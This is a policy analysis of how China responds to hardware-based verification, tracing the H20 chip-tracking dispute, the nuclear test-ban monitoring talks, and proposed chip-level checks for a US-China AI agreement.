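The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) dates from 8 May 2025, and the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) followed a week later with sponsors from both parties. A House version from August 2025 (U.S. House, 2025) would have required location verification for every covered chip before export.

Later versions leave more to the US Commerce Department. In June 2026 Representative Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding the measure to the annual defence bill. The amendment would give the department a year to require a security mechanism for AI data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show whether anyone had illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", which includes countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. It could be an on-site audit, a reliable company's periodic statement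 that it still has all its chips, or a reply to a landmark server. The department could also keep a record of each chip's location and user.

Huizenga's text also states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip working outside a permitted area) or physical changes to the hardware. This would only partly reassure a Chinese official, because the clause does not forbid a kill switch and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers. The department would also have to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of the chips, and could require stronger mechanisms later.

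The text makes no exception for chips that American companies sell lawfully to China. For those chips, a location check would do little to enforce export controls. It could show that a chip was in southern China, where its owner was allowed to have it, but timing alone could not reliably distinguish an internet company's data centre from a military laboratory in the same city. The United States would still learn that the chip was there and running. China therefore had a reasonable security objection to tracking on chips like the H20, even though the sponsors' main target was smuggling.

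The Chip Security Act was not law as of 5 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) dates the approval to 26 March and estimates that the Commerce Department would need ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million by 2031. The Senate's version of the defence bill would include the measure, according to a July news item reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026). In mid-November, negotiations were continuing and the final text was due in December, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). On 3 December, Politico reported that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott had for the first time backed a group of chip bills that committee members want in the defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip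 Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

### The summons of July 2025

Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with American export limits, but the Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025. Associated Press reporter Tang (2025) wrote in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that the administration reversed that decision in mid-July, about two weeks before the summons. Nvidia then expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China.

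US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal by saying that the H20 was not advanced and that selling it could curb Huawei's growth in China, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), a newsletter post that translates the CAC's statement. Their argument made the chip harder to accept in Beijing. Scepticism about the H20 then rose sharply in China, and the Chinese commerce ministry denied having asked for the ban to end.

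The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, warned on 21 July, before the summons, that some foreign chips might contain backdoors built in during design or manufacture. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Days later the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern.

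The CAC's statement cited American lawmakers' call for tracking, which Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) identifies as an apparent reference to the Chip Security Act. It also cited a claim by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The CAC told Nvidia to explain the risk and submit supporting documents.

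The statement cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Geopolitechs explains that all three allow regulators to summon a company over a serious risk, and that a summons is not normally a penalty. The relevant articles of the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law apply to companies that run networks or process personal data, a description that fits a company selling chips to data centres poorly. Even if the CAC found a violation, the fine for a company would be at most 500,000 yuan, about $70,000.

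When the CAC summoned Nvidia, it did not open a formal cybersecurity review, which could have done the company much more harm. The CAC opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. A regulator with evidence of a working backdoor would probably use the stronger procedure, although officials may have held back because trade relations with Washington were improving.

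### The evidence for a backdoor

The CAC published no test results and did not identify any function in the H20 that could track or disable it. No technical evidence of a backdoor in the chip has become public since. Nvidia told reporters that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, but it had billions of dollars in sales at stake, so its denial is not strong evidence either.

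The CAC's statement blurred the difference between what Nvidia could build and what the H20 contained. Later evidence supports part of the claim about Nvidia's abilities. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia staff had privately assured him they could implement the bill's tracking measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account. Foster said Nvidia put nothing in writing. The company did not answer the magazine's questions, and its industry association had called the measures "potentially infeasible" in March 2026.

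If Foster is right, Chinese officials had good reason to believe that Nvidia could add tracking. His account doesn't show that the H20 had tracking in 2025, and it doesn't cover remote shutdown. But the bill allows tracking through software or firmware alone, so Nvidia might be able to add it to chips already in use. An inspection of the H20 in July 2025 could not have ruled out a later addition of this kind.

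### Blocking and buying

Chinese officials discouraged purchases without announcing a ban. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that they had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. According to the newspaper, regulators had first asked Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers how their products compared with Nvidia's, and had concluded that the Chinese products matched what Nvidia was allowed to sell. That comparison matters much more to a regulator deciding whether domestic firms can take over the market than to one worried about a backdoor, though the second might still want to know whether buyers have an alternative.

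China did not keep Nvidia out for long. Washington later licensed sales of the H200, a more powerful chip, and ByteDance and Tencent had each bought about 10,000 by August 2026. This figure comes from a commentary by Jeff Smith of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The commentary was first published in The National Interest and is summarised in EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips*. Smith writes that Beijing has repeatedly blocked and then allowed Nvidia imports since mid-2025. He attributes this to a conflict between Huawei, which wants less competition, and AI companies such as ByteDance and DeepSeek, which need the chips. Huawei acknowledged in September 2026 that it could not make enough AI chips for the Chinese market.

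Some of the buyers had particular reason to fear a backdoor. Reuters reviewed procurement records and found that a university with deep ties to the Chinese military had bought H200 chips in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist (AsiaOne, *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, 2026). Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports that a state supercomputing centre under US sanctions also kept obtaining Nvidia products. These institutions might keep their machines off the internet, so that no landmark server or remote shutdown command could reach them. But if a government considered Nvidia chips too dangerous for private companies, one would expect it to stop a military-linked university from buying them first.

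The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated the sources of China's computing power, in figures that Smith cites. American chips provide about two-thirds of the total:

| Source of American chips | Share of AI computing capacity available to China | Main American threat to it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 18% | Refused or withdrawn export licences |
| Smuggling | 22% | Location verification and prosecutions |
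| Leased data centres abroad | 23% | Limits on remote access |

The last column is an inference from how each supply works. If the estimates are roughly right, China gets more capacity from smuggled chips than from lawful purchases, so location verification threatens an important part of its supply. Smuggling is hard to measure, but trade records also suggest that it is large. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found that the value of server imports China records from Taiwan is 75 times the value of server exports Taiwan records to China. Part of the gap does not reflect smuggling, because China counts goods by where they were made, even if they arrive through Malaysia, and the category includes ordinary servers. Prices are better evidence, because servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each,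 which Nanos and colleagues consider possible only if many contained AI chips.

Chinese intelligence officials may have helped with the smuggling. Smith cites a *New York Times* report that the Ministry of State Security had helped companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips for at least two years, through a unit that answered directly to the minister. If the report is right, the ministry was probably already doing this in July 2025, when it warned the public about backdoors in foreign chips. Its officials could have believed both that foreign chips were risky and that China needed them. They would also have had a motive to oppose location tracking that was separate from any concern about spying on Chinese data, because tracking could expose their suppliers.

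### The American restrictions of November 2026

By late 2026 the United States was doing more than China to keep Nvidia chips from China. On 16 November it announced that overseas data centres would in some cases need a licence to rent computing power to companies in China. It also added licensing requirements for certain advanced chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had also restricted seven Asian firms and that federal investigators were looking into whether anyone had illegally rerouted chips.

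The rental rule addressed a large gap. The *New York Times* had reported in September that Aivres, the California subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker, had sent more than $3 billion worth of computers with Nvidia's most advanced chips to Southeast Asia, where they served customers including ByteDance and Alibaba. Pao (2026) summarises the investigation in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks*. Location verification would not have caught this arrangement, because the chips stayed in their declared locations.

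On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping its licensed H200 and related products to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these products there in the previous quarter. China's commerce ministry complained that the new American rules undermined the market and disrupted global supply chains. According to the summary of Smith's commentary, China also called the remote-access rule economic coercion and threatened countermeasures.

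Chinese companies are replacing some Nvidia chips. In June, China Mobile's Hubei branch and Huawei tested Huawei's Ascend processors on a live telecoms network by running an AI model on long inputs, a task that suits Nvidia's H200. Chen Jing, an analyst quoted by Global Times, said domestic chips could already handle many of the tasks involved in running finished models, but that training new models was much harder because thousands of chips must work together reliably for months. He estimated that the Nvidia chips already in China could sustain companies' current operations for another six to twelve months. That estimate is somewhat more credible because it appeared in a state newspaper, which has reason to play down dependence on American chips.

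### What a defensive or protectionist state would have done

The table compares China's conduct with that of two imaginary governments, one concerned only with foreign spying and sabotage and the other only with its own chipmakers' sales.

| Event | Purely defensive state | Purely protectionist state | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington allows H20 sales | Inspect the chip before companies order many | Discourage orders once domestic makers can fill them | Demanded explanations, then discouraged orders |
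| Congress proposes tracking | Object, or ask for control over the keys and landmarks | Cite it as a reason to buy domestic chips, but welcome its effect on smuggling | Objected |
| Organisations want the H200 | Exclude military-linked buyers first | Exclude buyers whom Huawei can supply | Blocked and allowed imports by turns, while a military-linked university bought some |
| Washington tightens controls in 2026 | Accept the loss of a suspect product | Welcome the loss of a competitor | Protested |

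China's objection to location tracking is the strongest evidence for a security motive. A protectionist government should welcome a system that exposes smuggled Nvidia chips, because each smuggled chip might replace a Huawei sale. But the objection doesn't rule out protectionism, because such a government could still denounce the system in public to scare buyers away from Nvidia.

China's treatment of purchases fits industrial policy better than security. Officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's weaker chips when they thought domestic ones were good enough, but allowed purchases of the stronger H200, for which Huawei could not supply enough adequate substitutes. A faster chip carries no less risk of a backdoor. A state concerned about security might accept the same risk for a greater benefit, but it would then have reason to demand more safeguards for the H200 than for the H20,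 and no such demand is public.

The protest of November 2026 doesn't fit either imaginary government well. China protests against most American sanctions, so the protest alone is weak evidence that it wanted access to computing power, but the purchases and the smuggling also suggest that it did. The ZTE ban of 2018 had heightened China's fear of being cut off. That fear would lead officials to develop Huawei's chips, keep buying Nvidia's and resist any device that could help Washington stop the supply. It explains more of China's conduct than fear of espionage does. It also makes support for Huawei partly a security measure, so the benefit to Huawei doesn't show whether security or industrial policy came first.

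The desire for state access explains little of this dispute, because the Chinese police don't need Nvidia's help to get data from an H20 in a Chinese company's data centre.

China may also have wanted bargaining power. The summons came during trade talks and had almost no downside for China. Because officials avoided a formal review, they were free to drop the matter, and a Chinese negotiator could have offered to do so in exchange for better chips or a promise not to track them.

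The dispute does not show whether China would accept location checks under different terms. The American proposal gave Chinese regulators no control over the keys, the firmware or the landmark servers, and a check on smuggled chips could only reduce China's supply. An agreement that allowed China to own the chips it declared would remove the threat to its supply, but it would not give Chinese regulators control over the checks.

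## The nuclear test ban: Chinese bargaining with little industry at stake

The H20 was both a possible spying device and a competitor to Huawei's chips, so China's reasons for objecting to it are hard to separate. China's motives are easier to separate in the case of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). From January 1994 to August 1996, China negotiated over how foreigners would check that it had stopped testing nuclear weapons, its most sensitive military programme. Chinese companies had almost no sales at stake and the police had no use for the data, so commerce and state access explain little of China's resistance.

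The treaty bans all nuclear explosions. China signed it on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, but has not ratified it. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, including China and the United States. Until then a preparatory commission in Vienna, usually known as the CTBTO, builds and runs the monitoring network.

### The choice of instruments

*Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) is a detailed history of the talks by a disarmament campaigner who reported on them from Geneva and later interviewed China's chief negotiator, Sha Zukang. By Johnson's account, China wanted the treaty organisation to have its own satellites and about 60 ground sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. It opposed a network of infrasound stations, which detect very low-frequency sound waves. Most delegations thought the satellites too expensive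 and said the organisation could get such data from national and commercial satellites. That would have left China relying on images that other governments chose to share. China eventually dropped its demand for satellites and accepted the infrasound network.

The next dispute concerned radioactive gases such as xenon-133, which leak from underground explosions and can show that a tremor was a nuclear test. Every delegation in the expert group except China's came to support detectors for these gases. China's experts objected that the detectors would add greatly to the cost and would detect underground tests only at very close range. The cost argument is hard to believe, because China was also proposing satellites. In the final round of bargaining, China accepted gas detectors at 40 of the network's 80 radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactivity.

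In January 1996 Russia proposed extra stations near the nuclear powers' main test sites. China objected that the network already watched its own site, Lop Nor, more closely than the global average. American diplomats helped negotiators get around the objection by moving a planned station in Kazakhstan nearer the Chinese border, which did not require China's explicit agreement.

### Inspections and foreign intelligence

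China objected more strongly to inspections than to monitoring instruments. The United States wanted any member to be able to request an inspection based on its own intelligence. China, which said it had already been a victim of false American intelligence, wanted requests to be based only on data from the treaty's monitoring network. The final text allows the use of national intelligence if it is consistent with international law, a phrase that negotiators understood to exclude espionage. In return, China received little more than a statement from the chairman, Jaap Ramaker, that verification would respect sovereignty and rely on objective information.

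China threatened to withhold its signature over the voting rule for inspections. A 51-member Executive Council would decide whether an inspection went ahead. Ramaker's draft required a simple majority, which is 26 votes if every member takes part. China wanted two-thirds, or 34 votes, because it feared that the United States and its allies would outnumber it. Sha called the issue "make or break", then offered three-fifths after checking that Britain, France and Russia would accept it. The United States had insisted that nobody reopen the text, but it did not want China to follow India in rejecting the treaty. The two governments settled on 30 votes, halfway between 26 and 34. According to Johnson, this was the only substantive change to the chairman's final draft.

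The four extra votes make a modest difference. Europe and North America together hold 17 seats. If all 17 voted for an inspection, they would need 13 more votes under the final rule, compared with nine under a simple majority. China did not get a veto, so it could block an inspection only if 21 other members also withheld their support. It therefore accepted in principle that foreign inspectors could enter its territory against its wishes.

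| Subject | What China sought | What the treaty provides |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and pulse sensors | A place in the network | No place in the network |
| Infrasound | No stations | 60 stations |
| Noble-gas detectors | A decision at a later date | Detectors at 40 stations |
| Other states' intelligence | No role | A role, if consistent with international law |
| Time before inspectors arrive | Up to 24 days | At most a week after the request |
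| Votes to approve an inspection | 34 of 51 | 30 of 51 |

*China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a 1998 account by Zou Yunhua for CISAC, a Stanford University research centre, also identifies inspections as one of two issues on which China held firm late in the talks. The other was its demand that the treaty take effect only after every state able to test a nuclear weapon had joined, including India, Israel and Pakistan. Zou's account is sympathetic to Beijing but matches Johnson's on what China cared about most.

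### Fear of spies or room to cheat

A government planning secret tests would have taken many of the same positions. China objected to gas detectors and to closer monitoring of Lop Nor, both of which help to detect small underground tests. It favoured satellites and pulse sensors, which were mainly useful for detecting explosions in the upper atmosphere and in space. It also offered to let inspectors look for noble gases, but its proposed timetable allowed three days for consultation and three weeks for preparation, although its own experts had pointed out that xenon-133, one of those gases, would disappear after two weeks.

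However, governments with no treaty violations to hide can also fear inspectors. In 1984 the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a ban on chemical weapons, then retreated after the Soviet Union accepted the idea. Johnson reports that some American officials worried about giving adversaries a chance to spy. In the test-ban talks, Israel wanted slow and restricted inspections because it feared that hostile neighbours would use them to get into its nuclear facilities.

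China's concessions make it less likely that its main motive was to protect secret testing. It accepted the one-week limit and the gas detectors, both of which would have made cheating riskier. It held out for a rule that made inspections harder to start but did little to weaken them once they began. The treaty also lets a host country shield sensitive sites unrelated to testing and allows penalties for frivolous or abusive requests. Those protections would be much more useful to a government afraid of spies than to one hiding a test.

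Helping to design the system may also have made it easier for China to accept. In *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (Heilmann, 2016), Sha recalled that China had once been "very suspicious of all institutions established by the developed countries", partly because those countries had written the rules before China could take part. Zou describes the test-ban talks as the first major disarmament negotiation that China attended from beginning to end. China later supplied technology it had resisted. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the country donated two noble-gas detectors of its own design to the CTBTO's 2014 inspection exercise.

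### The stations on Chinese soil

The treaty places 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory in China, and Chinese institutions run them. The current status in this table comes from CTBTO's *Country Profiles*.

| Facility | Chinese operator or partner | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Radionuclide station, Lanzhou | Gansu's disease-control authority | Certified December 2016 |
| Radionuclide station, Guangzhou | Guangdong's radiation-monitoring centre | Certified September 2017 |
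| Primary seismic stations, Hailar and Lanzhou | Institute of Geophysics | Certified November 2017 |
| Radionuclide station, Beijing | Beijing's disease-control centre | Certified December 2017 |
| Infrasound station, Kunming | Unclear | Certified 2025 |
| Four auxiliary seismic stations | Earthquake authorities | Installed |
| Infrasound station, Beijing | Unclear | Under construction |
| Radionuclide laboratory, Beijing | National Data Centre | Planned |

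The armed forces also appear to have a say. When Lanzhou became the first certified station in China, the CTBTO's head thanked a general from the equipment department of the Central Military Commission, which commands the Chinese military. CTBTO's *First station certified in China* (2016) does not explain what the department does for the stations.

Certification confirms that a station meets the CTBTO's technical requirements. China's first station was certified 20 years after the country signed the treaty. In 2013 China and the CTBTO had begun the formal process of sending Chinese data to Vienna for evaluation, and the CTBTO marked the installation of the Kunming infrasound station that year. Kunming was not certified until 12 years later. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 293 (91%) of the 321 stations planned worldwide, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), but only six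 of the 11 in China.

Faulty equipment does not fully explain the delay, because the Lanzhou radionuclide station already worked well enough in 2011 to detect radioactivity from the Fukushima accident. The general told the CTBTO that the first certification showed the world China's positive attitude to the treaty. His remark suggests that Chinese leaders treated certification partly as a diplomatic signal to send when it suited them. More signals followed in October 2025, when China and the CTBTO began certifying the auxiliary stations at Sheshan and Xi'an (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry*, 2025).

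China has also not signed a facility agreement, which would give the CTBTO legal privileges such as exemption from customs duties. This is weak evidence of reluctance, because 39 of the 89 host countries have not signed one either. Even without an agreement, maintenance teams visited the Lanzhou and Guangzhou radionuclide stations in 2025, according to the CTBTO's annual report.

### Who holds the keys

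Other members need some assurance that nobody altered a Chinese station's readings on their way to Vienna. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a paper from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, recommended public-key signatures at all critical stations. Every member can check such signatures without being able to forge them.

Issuing certificates for the stations' keys is harder when the members distrust one another. In *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, Crawford and Chadwick describe how one international monitoring body did this. They do not name the body, but its sensors for airborne contaminants and for vibrations in the earth and oceans closely match the CTBTO's. A team at the station generates the key pair and sends the public half to a central office in messages signed by on-site observers. The office issues a certificate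 only after a minimum number of approvers agree. No single person can complete the process, and the device's manufacturer does not have to vouch for the key.

The technology was largely Western. Several member governments preferred DSA, an American signature standard, because its keys were designed only for signing, which raised fewer worries about exporting encryption. A British company supplied the certificate software. Members could examine some of the source code, and some contractors placed their code in escrow, where the organisation could review it. Staff complained that the procedures were a burden, and only a quarter to a third of the stations were signing data when Crawford and Chadwick wrote.

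The CTBTO still asks station operators to generate their own keys and request certificates. *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, the outline of an April 2026 course, covers the CTBTO's own software and several models of digitizer, the device that turns a sensor's signal into data. The digitizers come from Güralp in Britain, Nanometrics in Canada and Kinemetrics in the United States. Güralp's *CD1.1 User Manual* describes one arrangement in which a hardware card generates the key pair, signs the data and never releases the private key, much as a TPM protects its endorsement key.

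If the Chinese stations follow this general scheme, China already hosts a small root of trust for a treaty. Chinese staff would hold and operate the signing device, an international body would certify its key, and foreign companies probably supplied its design. China would have given up most of what it demanded for bank computers and office printers, including Chinese algorithms and Chinese certification of the keys.

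The Chinese stations probably sign their data, since they passed the CTBTO's technical tests, but the CTBTO's announcements of the certifications do not mention signatures or identify the digitizers, the algorithm or the people who approve the certificates. It is also unclear how foreign signing hardware would have complied with Chinese law, which restricted the use of foreign encryption products until December 2017, a year after the Lanzhou radionuclide station was certified. The encryption regulator may have granted an exception, decided that a digitizer was not an encryption product, or approved Chinese hardware instead.

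A signature from such a station also proves less than a TPM's report, because it does not show what software the device was running. An operator could disturb the sensor, and the false reading would still carry a valid signature. Crawford and Chadwick describe tamper alarms and overlapping stations as defences. Data from the Hailar and Lanzhou seismic stations pass through the National Data Centre in Beijing, according to CTBTO's *2017* (2017). Signatures would expose any alteration there, but they could not stop the Chinese authorities from cutting the connection.

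### The accusation of 2026

In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. CTBTO (2026) replied that its network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart that day, far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which it can identify a nuclear test. The readings came from a station in Kazakhstan, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. This may be the station that negotiators moved towards the Chinese border in 1996.

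China has used the network to defend itself against an American accusation of nuclear testing. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited the CTBTO's finding that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The finding did not clear China, because a small enough explosion could have escaped identification. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found that satellite images did not settle the question either. But Li could answer the accusation with findings from a body that Washington also supports, which he could not have done under an American-controlled inspection system. A government can more easily trust a monitor whose findings help it, and the network has yet to produce one that clearly incriminates China.

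An inspection might have resolved the dispute, but CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, notes that none can take place until the treaty enters into force. The 30-vote rule has therefore never been tested. China's acceptance of it in 1996 is much better evidence of what Chinese negotiators would sign than of what the Chinese military would allow during an inspection.

### Why a data centre would be harder

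A seismic station reveals little that China could otherwise keep secret, because stations in neighbouring countries record many of the same tremors. But a signed report from an AI data centre might reveal which programs a company or the army was running. China could therefore accept a foreign-certified key at Hailar and still refuse one in a data centre, even if its only concern in both places was espionage.

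The stations outside China also mean other governments need to trust the Chinese ones less. If Lanzhou sent false data about a large explosion, Kazakhstan's readings could expose it. No sensor abroad can record the calculations inside a Chinese data centre in the same way, so a foreign government would depend much more on the chip that signed the data centre's report, and China would have more reason to care who made the chip.

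China also has little to fear from the maker of a digitizer. If a foreign company disabled one remotely, the test ban organization in Vienna would lose some data, but Chinese industry would be unaffected. Disabling thousands of AI chips, however, would deprive Chinese companies of computing power they need.

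## What hardware verification of an AI agreement would ask of China

China and the United States opened official talks on AI risks in 2026, but the published accounts of their meetings do not mention verification. Researchers have designed ways to verify agreements that neither government has proposed. Some of these methods rely on chips from one country, while others assume that any chip may contain a backdoor.

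### What the two governments have discussed

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. After the first meeting, in Beijing, China announced a government dialogue on AI as a formal result, but Washington did not at first issue a matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The paper warned that concerns including access and verification could disrupt the talks.

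At the second meeting, in Washington in September, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They disagreed on how much to restrain the technology. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi called for safeguards while Trump resisted new curbs.

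An exchange of testing methods is the closest the official agenda has come to verification. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a government can describe its tests without letting anyone confirm that it ran them.

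Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention a military commitment. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nine days later neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

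No Chinese official appears to have taken a public position on using chips to verify an AI agreement, though officials may have discussed verification in private. The closest statement is the CAC's objection to location tracking in the H20 dispute, which concerned American export controls rather than a treaty.

Some Chinese experts have begun to discuss verification. The Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong co-wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a twelve-author paper that appeared five days after the Shenzhen meeting. It considers three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and discusses how the two countries could develop verification technology that both trust. It adds that finding arrangements acceptable to both will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities. The paper is evidence that Chinese scholars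 will work on verification with foreigners, but it does not commit Beijing to anything. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has also urged both governments in a commentary to move quickly on the dialogue, though support for talks is much weaker evidence of what China would allow inside its data centres.

### How far the proposals trust the chip

Most verification researchers have in mind a stricter agreement than anything on the official agenda. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), for example, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training. Every AI chip would be kept in a monitored facility. If inspectors could not determine what some of the hardware was doing, the operator would have to switch it off and let them confirm that it stayed off.

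*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this plan with seven others. It divides the task into checking that known data centres obey the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, four include checks built into the chip, and four include kill switches, which Chinese officials would be especially likely to resist. Only three include inspections of chip factories, where someone could add a backdoor to a design that had none.

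The taxonomy barely addresses the problem China raises. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments manage to implement the measures. They leave out objections based on sovereignty and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Their analysis avoids depending on either country's chips only by setting aside the question of whose chips to trust.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, is one of the three proposals that include factory inspections. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it also combines checks inside the chip with outside devices, cameras and surprise inspections. A backdoor in one country's chips would weaken such a system but not necessarily defeat it.

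*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, proposes six layers of verification with the same kind of redundancy, so that each layer should be able to detect violations on its own. The first layer is security features inside the AI chip. Outside the chip, the second is taps on the network cables between chips, and the third is sensors that measure things such as power use. The last three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage.

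Baker and colleagues take backdoors seriously, listing "untrusted suppliers" among the severe security problems of the first layer and saying that insecure chips might need replacing. One remedy would be to scan a finished chip and check it against the design files, but they class this as an open research problem. The network taps and sensors can work with untrusted chips if both sides have vetted the taps and sensors themselves. Until researchers make substantial progress, though, they expect that a determined government could get around the chip-based layer and the two outside it.

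*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second, smaller processor to each AI chip. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the chip and everything outside it, in a sealed enclosure that erases the secret keys if anyone breaks in. It could confirm that a training run stayed under a limit without revealing the run's exact size or any details of the model. Anyone could inspect the processor's design, and every government involved would monitor its production. The owner, or a group of states acting jointly, could set the rules it enforces.

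An open design makes it harder to hide a backdoor, but not impossible. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a designer could introduce a weakness too subtle for later reviewers to spot, as some people suspected the NSA of doing with DES, an American encryption standard from the 1970s. They offer three ways to build trust. Experts from all sides could review an existing design, which is the only option that might leave one state's design in place. The countries could also design a new one together, or each bloc could supply its own processor, with the system requiring both processors to agree.

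The military promise Bessent described would be among the hardest to check this way. A guarantee processor in a drone might verify how the drone's software was configured, but Petrie and colleagues call this speculative because an army could swap out the chip once a war began.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests a data centre that both sides trust, possibly in a neutral country. A Chinese company would declare what it had run, and inspectors would repeat part of the work there to see whether the results matched. The inspectors would then rely less on the company's own chips, but they would need chips they could trust in the shared centre. Scher and Thiergart call hardware backdoors "highly relevant" and would trust none of the usual suppliers by default, including Nvidia, Intel and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Their proposal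 would reduce the number of chips that must be trusted from hundreds of thousands to perhaps a few thousand, but they think that establishing this trust might take years of collaboration.

### Five arrangements

These proposals suggest five ways to set up verification. The predictions below are inferences from what each motive should make China defend, and China has not stated these positions. The predictions assume an agreement that limits the size of training runs and applies equally to both countries. "Bargain" means China would agree if the terms changed, and "refuse" means China could agree only if the arrangement's central feature changed. The security column covers fear of spying and of being cut off.

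| Arrangement | Security | Industrial policy | State access |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-made checks on US chips | Refuse, unless a Chinese body shares control of keys and updates | Bargain for Chinese AI chips to qualify too | Accept |
| Each side's own root of trust | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Two roots that must both sign | Bargain for an inspection, not a shutdown, when they disagree | Accept, if Chinese firms supply one of them | Accept, if companies can still decrypt their own data |
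| Jointly designed, openly inspected chip | Bargain over factories and keys | Bargain over production and patents | Refuse, unless the chip only signs reports |
| Monitoring from outside the chip | Bargain over network taps and inspectors | Accept | Accept |

The choice of algorithm should cause little trouble in any row, because the TPM 2.0 compromise already allows for both countries' algorithms.

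### Working through the two-root arrangement

Suppose the agreement limits any single training run to 10^25 operations. Four of the proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's taxonomy set a limit, and theirs range from 10^24 to 10^27. A data centre in Guizhou has 10,000 AI chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity on average. A 20-day run lasts 1,728,000 seconds, so the total is

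10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1,728,000 ≈ 6.9 × 10^24 operations

This is within the limit, which the same chips would pass after about 29 days.

Each AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with two small processors, one Chinese and one American, and both count the chip's operations. At the end of the run, each processor signs the statement "below 10^25" if its own count supports it. The statement is valid only with both signatures. Data centres in the United States have the same pair of processors.

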